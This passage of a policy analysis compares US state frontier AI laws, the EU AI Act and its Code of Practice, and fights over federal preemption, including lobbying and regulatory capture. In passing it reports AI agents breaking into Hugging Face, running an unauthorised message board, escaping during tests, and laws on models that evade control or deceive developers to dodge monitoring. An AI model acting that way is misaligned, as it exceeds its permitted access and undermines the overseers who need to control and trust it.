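A better version of his objection appears in Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which points out that many thresholds missed "reasoning" models, because these gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Ball would regulate companies instead of models. The later New York and Illinois laws partly fix the problem by counting the extra training towards the total, but a developer that finds a more efficient way to train a dangerous model can still stay under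 the threshold.

### Three laws on one template

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, co-led by Li, that recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed that approach and became law in September 2025.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that June. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, finds that most of the amendments brought the act into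 line with California's law.

Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in 2026. It uses the same core template as the California and New York laws but adds independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that campaigners had wanted audits in the other two states but failed to keep them in the final texts.

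| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act, final text (2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
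| Ability to shut down | Compulsory | None | None | None |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
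| AI companies in favour | Anthropic, cautiously, and Musk of xAI | Anthropic before it passed, OpenAI later | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |

OpenAI's position changed the most. It fought SB 1047, but its *Public policy agenda* supports all three later laws as steps towards a federal framework.

### From preventing harm to publishing a plan

New York allows the clearest comparison because legislators rewrote the same act. The June 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a developer to put appropriate safeguards in place and prohibited it from deploying a model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text (New York State Senate, 2026) drops both duties and instead requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its own framework. The framework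 has to describe, for example, how the company sets its danger thresholds and how it reviews its precautions before deploying a model, but the act does not stop the company from deploying a dangerous model after that review.

If a model helped someone make a nerve agent, the attorney general could have argued under the June text that the safeguards were inadequate. Under the final text, the main issue is whether the company followed its plan, so a company that followed a bad plan has complied. Developers also no longer have to publish their safety plans before they release a model, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul's changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company to which the main duties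 apply, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

This is a nearly pure case of dilution, because the three later laws kept the reason for SB 1047 but no longer require anyone to prevent loss of control. They also describe that risk more precisely. SB 1047 described it indirectly, as criminal conduct without much human oversight. The later laws list a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk in its own right, and they have a category of incident for models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring.

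The later laws also narrowed the reporting duties. SB 1047 would have required a company to report a model that acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The later laws require a report of lost control only when it kills or injures someone, and a report of deception only when it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Their unauthorised message board might count as deception, but lawyers could dispute whether it showed that higher risk.

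The new laws are stronger in two ways than the bill Newsom vetoed. The attorney general can seek a fine for a broken promise or a missing report before any harm occurs, which Anthropic's amendments to that bill had mostly ruled out. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. British MPs are still asking for controls on internal use.

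A company can comply with California's law by doing very little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) reports that xAI satisfies the law with a "barebones" framework that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. This is hard to attribute to ignorance of the safety argument, since Musk has warned about superintelligence for years and supported SB 1047. An earlier version of the framework, from August 2025, included a standard that a company can meet without making anyone much safer: one condition for release was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its beliefs under pressure.

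Bullock thinks California has no realistic way to demand a better plan. The penalties may even make plans worse by encouraging companies to keep them vague, since detailed promises give the attorney general more to enforce. Competition for staff and customers encourages more detail, and the frameworks of xAI's main competitors are more detailed than its own, but that was also true before the law.

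### The case for disclosure

The best defence of these laws is that nothing stronger could get a governor's signature. Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that included a duty to prevent harm, and Governor Hochul agreed to sign New York's bill only if legislators removed a similar duty. Bullock, who calls himself "an AI safety guy", thinks it was good that California regulated lightly, despite xAI's framework.

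Disclosure requirements also do more than their critics tend to acknowledge. Once a company has published a promise, the state can fine it for breaking the promise or lying about it. The laws protect employees who report a serious danger. Legislators learn which precautions companies already take, so it is harder for a company to claim later that those precautions are impossible. New York's Department of Financial Services can write additional reporting rules, although Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies very closely. The laws don't prevent ordinary lawsuits, so the victims of a disaster could still sue a negligent developer.

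Illinois suggests that disclosure rules can lead to stronger requirements, in this case audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the House had passed it unanimously and only five senators had voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). One of its sponsors alluded to Claude Mythos at the signing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the company or taking a fee that depends on the result. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

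The Illinois audits are narrower than the ones in SB 1047. Both provisions, in similar wording, call for an independent audit of whether the developer met its duties. Under SB 1047, those duties included taking reasonable care and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In Illinois, the main duty is to follow the company's own framework. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its plan, have the evaluator confirm it, and still release something dangerous.

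The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers the least trouble, and he thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to stop them. Banks had a similar arrangement with credit-rating agencies before 2008, and it worked badly. TechNet, an industry association, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Both complaints are about the lack of standards, which the state has until January 2028 to remedy. MultiState thinks the delay gives the AI safety community time to build the necessary expertise, which would give it a practical role in enforcing the law.

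The danger of what Newsom called a "false sense of security" remains. His phrase applies more to a law that enforces xAI's framework than to the bill he vetoed.

### Did the companies capture the law?

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gains so much influence over the rules that they serve its interests instead of the public's. People use the term for two different accusations. One is that large AI companies, like Yandle's bootleggers, use talk of catastrophe to get burdensome rules that keep small competitors out. The other is that they use their influence to get rules that hardly constrain them.

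The record doesn't support the first accusation. Altman's call for licences did look like a request for regulation that would benefit his company, but OpenAI then opposed the first serious state bill. All three laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from the framework duty, though a start-up that can afford to train a new frontier model may have to publish a short report about it. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme.

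Much more evidence supports the second accusation. The companies invented safety frameworks with the AI safety community's help, and the states then made the frameworks compulsory without setting a minimum standard. The New York legislature describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as an industry best practice in the act's findings, and it presents the law as a way to make disclosure consistent.

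Illinois also considered a more blatantly weak bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI backed in early 2026. It would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), this protection would apply if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The law professor Gabriel Weil called this approach "pretty indefensible", as quoted in Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026). OpenAI said the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

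Ball proposed a respectable version of this trade, in which developers who submit to government-authorised private inspectors would get protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. The inspectors would hold developers to a heightened standard of care. SB 3444 offered more protection in return for much less scrutiny.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported SB 3261, which covered both catastrophic risk and child safety and would have made developers liable for severe emotional distress or physical harm to children. Neither company got the bill it preferred, but both supported SB 315, which passed and contains no liability shield or child-safety plan.

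Splits like this make it hard to say that "the industry" captured these laws. Anthropic's endorsement helped SB 53, while OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz fund a political committee that targeted the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores. But companies that disagree about regulation can still each weaken a law. Anthropic, the large company most open to regulation, got the pre-harm penalties removed from SB 1047, and its less supportive competitors lobbied for a veto of the amended bill. OpenAI and Anthropic eventually agreed on a template that mostly requires what they were already doing.

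Research on regulatory capture helps to describe these tactics but can't show how much they mattered. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly about weak or absent regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 mentioned advocacy. This fits what happened in New York rather well, but the interviews reflect only what a small sample of experts believe about influence.

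In "Anti-Regulatory AI" (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that safety techniques such as evaluations and alignment methods can serve as tools of legal influence by directing regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The path from Anthropic's first framework to the RAISE Act is close to what they describe. However, their conceptual analysis, supported by examples, can show how a safety practice might displace regulation but not what legislators would have done without it. In California, the legislature passed a stricter bill after the frameworks already existed, and the governor vetoed it.

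The 2026 paper *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on broader evidence, sorting industry influence into 27 mechanisms and looking for them in 100 news articles. The articles help show how varied the tactics are, but they can't establish how common each one is, because journalists report on conflict and scandal more than on routine meetings. A report that a company tried to influence a law also doesn't prove that it succeeded.

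*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether businesses capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence that nobody else can match. The study examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude only that comments alone are probably not the means of capture. They studied federal agencies, and a company that can call a governor's office has little need to cite evidence in a public comment. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator.

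Carpenter's point applies to Newsom and Hochul. Both had their own reasons to worry about losing AI companies, and Hochul could reasonably prefer one set of rules across states. A governor who fears for the state's economy may weaken a bill even when companies lobby very little. Still, the three laws closely match the large companies' preferences, and nearly all of New York's changes favoured developers. This supports the charge that companies got a weak law, but not the charge that they used fear of catastrophe to shut out competitors. The best evidence against complete capture is that Illinois enacted its audit requirement even though TechNet, whose members include the largest technology companies, objected to it in committee.

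## The EU AI Act: how general-purpose models came under the law

The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly hold companies to their own safety plans. The European Union's AI Act, which has taken effect in stages since 2024, goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, included no rules for such models.

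### A law about uses

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and left most others almost alone. The EU takes a similar approach to lifts and toys, which works because their manufacturers know what they are for. But a language model has no single purpose. The same model can write a poem, rank job applicants and explain how a virus spreads. Under the proposal, a firm that built a hiring tool on such a model would have had to meet the high-risk duties, but the model's developer would not have.

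The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, asked the EU in 2021 to cover general-purpose systems. The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, first considered exempting them. *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that by December 2022 the Council wanted to apply some high-risk requirements to these systems but left the hard questions to the Commission. The Council adopted this position within a week of ChatGPT's release, so governments must have worked it out earlier. General-purpose models were already on the agenda, but ChatGPT made them the most contested part of the law.

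In March 2023, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they wrote complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. In April, Benifei, Tudorache and ten colleagues published an open letter responding to the call for a pause. They agreed with the call's core message but rejected some of its more alarmist statements, and asked for rules designed for very powerful AI. Legislators rarely state so openly which of the AI safety community's arguments they are adopting and which they are leaving out.

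Critics of the big technology companies wanted something similar for different reasons. That same month, the AI Now Institute and more than 50 experts argued that the EU should regulate general-purpose models throughout their development, because harms such as bias begin with the training data. So people who disagreed about extinction risk all wanted developers to have duties, but the companies did not. Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", which would have left most of the work to its customers.

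The Parliament's final position, from June 2023, was milder than the March proposal. Foundation models would not count as high-risk by default, but their developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Extinction was not listed among these risks. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The AI safety community had helped to widen the law's scope, but at this stage rights groups had more influence on its content.

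### Mistral and the autumn of 2023

About 150 European companies responded within weeks with an open letter. They warned of disproportionate costs and liability, and of a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. One of the letter's initiators was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022. He was now an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in May 2023 that soon raised €105 million. O wrote that the rules on foundation models would in effect ban European language models.

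The French government agreed with him. In November, as negotiators from the Parliament, Council and Commission tried to finish the act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct. Under their proposal, the act would regulate only how AI was used. Developers would publish information about their models, and at first would face no penalties for breaking a code. Germany had its own start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha.

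The French government had its own reason to worry about the rules, because it wanted a national champion in AI and rules might hurt one. O had access, a financial interest and a position that his old government adopted, but he doesn't deserve most of the credit or blame. Even French politicians were divided. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the act, publicly dismissed Mistral's arguments as a defence of its own business. In February 2024, after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard for months that lighter rules would help Europe to compete with American companies.

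Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023 that set two tiers of rules. Developers of any general-purpose model have to write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, including by attacking their safeguards. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

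A *systemic risk* is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a large impact on the EU market, because the models have a wide reach or because they may harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The explanatory text gives examples from both camps: weapons of mass destruction, models that copy themselves and failures of "alignment with human intent", but also harmful bias and discrimination. This bundling allowed everyone who wanted duties on developers to support the same clause.

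The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A common rough estimate of that number is six times the model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it) times the tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters passes the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the category.

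This threshold is one of the clearer signs of the AI safety community's influence. *Frontier AI Regulation* had discussed defining frontier models by training compute in July 2023, and Joe Biden's executive order did so that October, with a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. But the EU's threshold also suited France, because in December 2023 it probably covered only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, and none of Mistral's models. The three governments also kept a version of their codes, since developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. But the underlying duties are binding, and developers can be fined for breaching them.

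### The Code of Practice, draft by draft

The act doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk, or which ones matter most. The Commission's new AI Office left that to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society taking part. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) lists the nine people who led the work on the safety and security chapter. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair, as was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. Marietje Schaake, another chair, was a former member of the European Parliament and a critic of corporate power over technology, so the leaders did not all come from the AI safety community. Still, the arrangement closely fits Haas's account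 of how experts gain influence.

The first draft, published in November 2024, named six systemic risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The third draft made it compulsory to assess four.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | On the main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
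| Cyber-attacks | On the main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | On the main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale manipulation | On the main list | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| AI that automates AI research | On the main list | Not among the compulsory four | A possible source of other risks |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the main list | Optional | An example to consider |

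Discrimination moved to the optional list only in the third draft, as Tech Policy Press noted. It joined risks to privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and democratic processes. The drafters' legal reason was that a systemic risk is defined as one specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate too. They also thought other laws dealt with these risks better, including the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

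The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, disputed both reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The act's text lists bias and discrimination among the risks from these models. CDT also cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers, so at least one kind of discrimination seems to grow with capability. On the second reason, the rules for high-risk systems apply to the company that sells a hiring tool, but that company can't retrain the underlying model. Under the draft, it would not even receive the developer's documentation of biases in the training data.

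CDT was persuasive on the practical point. The drafters had a reasonable argument on the legal one, because the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are in the act and the Parliament had voted for them. But the same definition also mentions fundamental rights, and the drafters chose to read the "high-impact capabilities" wording strictly rather than read the mention of rights generously.

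Under the final text, companies must always assess the four compulsory risks, which include loss of control. They must also list other risks that could be systemic, using examples that include non-discrimination and privacy, and decide which of them are. A company can therefore list discrimination and then drop it after concluding that it is not specific to advanced models.

So catastrophic-risk language displaced rights language only on the compulsory list, and the act's definition hasn't changed. The AI safety community did not get everything it wanted either, because AI that automates AI research, which many of its members consider the most dangerous development, lost its separate place on the list too. The Code's provisions on publication also became weaker, as Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes. The second draft encouraged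 companies to publish their safety documents, but the third asked for this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risk.

The Code calls for a company safety framework like those that the American states require, but sets a higher standard. The framework has to be "state-of-the-art", which would probably rule out a barebones plan like the one xAI uses in California. Companies must define tiers of risk, estimate when their models will reach the next tier, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. Before putting a model on the market, they must decide whether its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. A familiar weakness is that each company writes its own definition of "acceptable".

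### Signatures and first enforcement

By August 2025 Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had signed all three chapters of the Code, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes commitments on loss of control, and called other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

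Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the act, but they have to show compliance in some other way. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only formal European standards do, and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

For the first year, the AI Office could not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office has much more legal power than Britain's AI Security Institute but far fewer people to test models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

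OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face just before the powers took effect. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

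In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered about their agents' break-ins were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," Virkkunen said. The Commission, which has the power to impose fines, later asked further questions about loss of control, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

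The Commission might not be able to use that power here. The act exempts research, and lawyers question whether it covers agents that escaped during tests. If it doesn't, the most serious public cases of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions will fall outside the law, even though its Code requires signatories to assess that risk. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research. Both companies signed the Code, which describes risk management as covering development before release. That makes their position more awkward, but a voluntary code can't widen the scope of a law.

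Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. In November, three policy groups, joined by two members of the Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had urged EU leaders to use the full range of measures, up to taking models off the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

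### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the act. In November the Commission proposed part of what they wanted in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The section on AI became law in July 2026.

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and migration, were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This postpones most of the protection against discrimination. The Omnibus didn't delay the duties on general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office wider powers. It also strengthened people's rights by banning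 AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real because they mainly give the EU more time. She writes as a critic of overregulation, though. The delay has real consequences for a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in early 2027.

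The reasoning behind the Code is also weaker now. In March 2025 the drafters could say that the high-risk rules would deal with discrimination from August 2026, but those rules now start 16 months later. The privacy law they cited may also become less strict. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl 2026) reports that national governments agreed in October on a position that would allow more use of personal data to train AI, though the Parliament still has to negotiate it. The drafters could not have known all this, but the AI Office could respond by making the assessment of discrimination compulsory again.

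### Lobbying or filtering

Corporate lobbying is the obvious explanation for the final form of the act and the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023 up to mid-October. Companies and trade associations took part in 185 of them, and civil society in about one in ten. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings, 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording for dozens of provisions.

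These figures are clear evidence of unequal access, but much weaker evidence of influence. The group also concluded that the technology companies had largely prevented serious requirements for foundation models, but a few weeks later the negotiators agreed on binding ones.

In 2025 the same campaigners and a German group, LobbyControl, examined the drafting of the Code. They found that model developers had special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants joined large online meetings where they could submit questions and vote for other people's questions. Some extra contact with the companies that have to follow a code is reasonable, but it's harder to justify giving rights groups so much less contact when the chairs were deciding whether rights would stay on the list.

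Companies' preferences are easier to establish than their influence. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed 505 submissions to a public consultation that the Commission held in 2020. Every type of organisation expressed concerns about AI and supported some regulation. Businesses were less worried than others and preferred laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with a stronger AI industry. This fits the later resistance from France and Germany, but the study measured what organisations asked for, not whether they got it.

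*Institutional filtering* is a rival explanation. EU officials have to turn proposals into duties that companies can follow and courts can enforce, so they drop claims that don't fit this form, whoever makes them. Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, tested this by comparing submissions to the same consultation with the final act. Beliefs about oversight, administrative responsibility and regulatory design persisted more visibly than broad claims about values or strategy. The submissions also formed groups that cut across industry, civil society and public authorities, which a simple contest between companies and everyone else doesn't easily explain.

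Lake's study, a master's thesis from Leiden University, makes no causal claim. The submissions it analyzes date from 2020, before the debate on general-purpose models began, so it can't show how that debate went. Part of the result may also simply reflect what laws contain, since a law consists mostly of administrative duties and will resemble submissions that discuss them.

Filtering explains some of what happened to general-purpose models. EU lawyers could do little with a call to pause AI in a law about placing products on the market, but a compute threshold and a duty to test fit easily. Filtering also explains the official reason for the Omnibus, which was that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

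But the Code's compulsory list includes loss of control and leaves out discrimination. If filtering had kept the risks that officials could administer most easily, the result should have been the opposite. Discrimination has decades of European case law behind it and many statistical measures, while loss of control has no agreed test. Missing standards don't fully explain the Omnibus either, since general-purpose models have no standards at all and their rules took effect on time.

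Lobbying explains the list somewhat better. The largest developers already tested for weapons and cyber-attack risks under their own frameworks, so requiring them to assess those risks added little work, while a duty to assess discrimination would have meant new work and new liability. Hugging Face argued in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that the compulsory assessments would exclude smaller developers and researchers. That complaint fits Yandle's account of bootleggers, who benefit from rules that shut out their competitors.

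Who the drafters were probably mattered at least as much. Several had spent years working on loss of control, and they were interpreting a definition that could support either list. Groups such as AlgorithmWatch had long objected to narratives about long-term risk, but they commented on the text rather than writing it. Lobbying by companies, and by the governments that wanted to protect them, better explains the weaker duties of 2023. After the experts had lost some of those arguments in the negotiations, the Commission asked them to write the details.

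## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

The US Congress has passed nothing comparable to the EU's single AI law for 27 countries, so the most detailed American rules for frontier models are the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress could displace these at any time, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call *preemption*. States can still add stricter rules if the federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling.

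AI companies generally want a federal ceiling on state AI regulation, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. Republican leaders have tried several times since the spring of 2025 to establish one. The AI safety community has helped defeat these attempts, alongside allies who are mostly concerned with issues other than superintelligence.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to Donald Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. The clause contained no federal safety rules to replace those laws. The House passed the bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who had voted for it, then said she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had.

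The Senate was using a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to budget matters, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

Opponents of preemption had little in common. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots that talk to children. Unions, including the Teamsters, wanted state laws on driverless lorries and on software that manages workers. Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects singers' voices from AI imitation. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Conservative populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, saw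 preemption as a gift to technology companies they already distrusted.

The AI safety community wanted to protect a few bills, including New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which the moratorium would have made very hard to enforce. Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing this quickly, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

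Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, largely decided the outcome. At the end of June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and artists' voices, as long as they didn't burden AI too heavily. Critics said this condition would undo the exemptions, and she withdrew her support a day later. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against removal.

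That count exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Blackburn's short-lived deal is more informative. It offered something to parents and musicians but nothing to people worried about catastrophic risk. If she had kept to it, the AI safety community would probably have lost its state laws for five years, however good its arguments were.

### The defence bill and the December order

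Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to pass preemption by adding it to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated clauses because Congress reliably passes it. Trump publicly called for one federal standard in place of fifty state ones. Many of the same groups objected, and in early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that preemption would have to go in another bill.

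On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would not override state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The child safety exception was probably a lesson from July, since it removed the objection that was hardest to answer in public.

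Only Congress or a court can displace a state law, so Trump's executive order worked mainly as a threat, and it wasn't very effective. New York and Illinois went ahead with their frontier AI laws, and six months after Trump's warning, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### What the Great American AI Act offered

These attempts offered the AI safety community little in exchange for giving up the state laws, but Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, eventually offered more. Writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, Charlie Bullock says that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos helped change her mind.

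On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment rather than a formal bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed it, for rather different reasons, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that fifty different state laws would leave America behind China. Trahan talked about threats to national security, safety and jobs. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called the draft "an encouraging first step" and said he wanted to hear from the people it would affect.

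*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, sets out the terms. Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. They could not punish whistleblowers. These requirements resemble the state laws, but two additions go further.

The first was a power for the Commerce Secretary to set minimum standards by regulation. California has no such standards, which is why xAI can comply with a barebones framework.

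The second was a new kind of private inspector, an *independent verification organisation*. Each large developer would have to hire at least one, licensed by CAISI, the federal testing centre. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these inspectors would judge whether the company's plan itself reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including the risk of losing control of a model. Ball's proposal also uses licensed private inspectors, but it would give companies protection from lawsuits in return. The draft offered no such protection and left ordinary product-liability claims intact.

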